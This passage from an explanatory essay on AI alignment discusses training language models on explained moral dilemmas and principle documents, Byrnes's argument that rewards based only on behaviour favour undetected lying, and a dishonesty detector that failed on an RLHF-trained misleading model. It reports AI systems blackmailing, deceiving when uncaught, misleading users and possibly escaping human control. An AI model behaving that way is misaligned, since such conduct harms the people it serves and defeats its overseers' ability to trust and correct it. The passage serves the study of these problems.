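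Training on dilemmas so close to the test might teach a model only to pass the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) as the dilemmas did with 85 million, and better results on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

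In further experiments, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

This approach supplies the reasons behind human judgements, which a score leaves out. Someone who knows why a particular lie was bad is more likely to recognize the same problem in a misleading omission than someone who knows only that the lie was bad. The results suggest that something similar is true of language models. However, most of the training used examples instead of rewards, so the approach complements a reward model but doesn't repair one. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that favours bad behaviour. It also doesn't reveal a model's actual reason for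 a particular answer.

### Can a reward tell honesty from undetected dishonesty?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that this last gap is the most dangerous. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. As with the lie detector in the reward machine, such a reward can penalize only the lies that something detects, so a lie that nobody can detect still increases the reward, however large the penalty is. A system therefore gets less reward by following the rule "never lie" than by following "never lie if you might get caught". Byrnes expects a system trained this way to learn the second rule, starting with small violations, and eventually to look for chances to escape human control.

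He thinks people are different because their brains reward and punish thoughts as well as actions. Someone can feel ashamed of a dishonest plan that nobody else will know about. A designer could try to imitate this by making the reward depend on the model's internal activity, but that would require a reliable way to recognize dishonest thoughts. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that used a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

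The first half of Byrnes's argument is hard to dispute, since a reward must be the same for policies that leave the same evidence. The step from the reward to what the system learns is weaker, because a language model also learns from a huge amount of human writing and from examples. The best evidence for this reply comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained models on two sets of examples in which the assistant made the same choice, refusing to do wrong. The models behaved very differently in new dilemmas depending on how well the examples explained that choice. What a model learns about honesty can therefore depend on more than which actions training favours.

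The reply has limits, because the later reinforcement learning in that study rewarded harmless behaviour and gave the model no reason to deceive anyone. The tests also measured only outward behaviour, so a model that hid its aims well enough would have passed them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour. Byrnes applies the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The reply is therefore less convincing for models that get more of their abilities from rewards and fewer from human writing.
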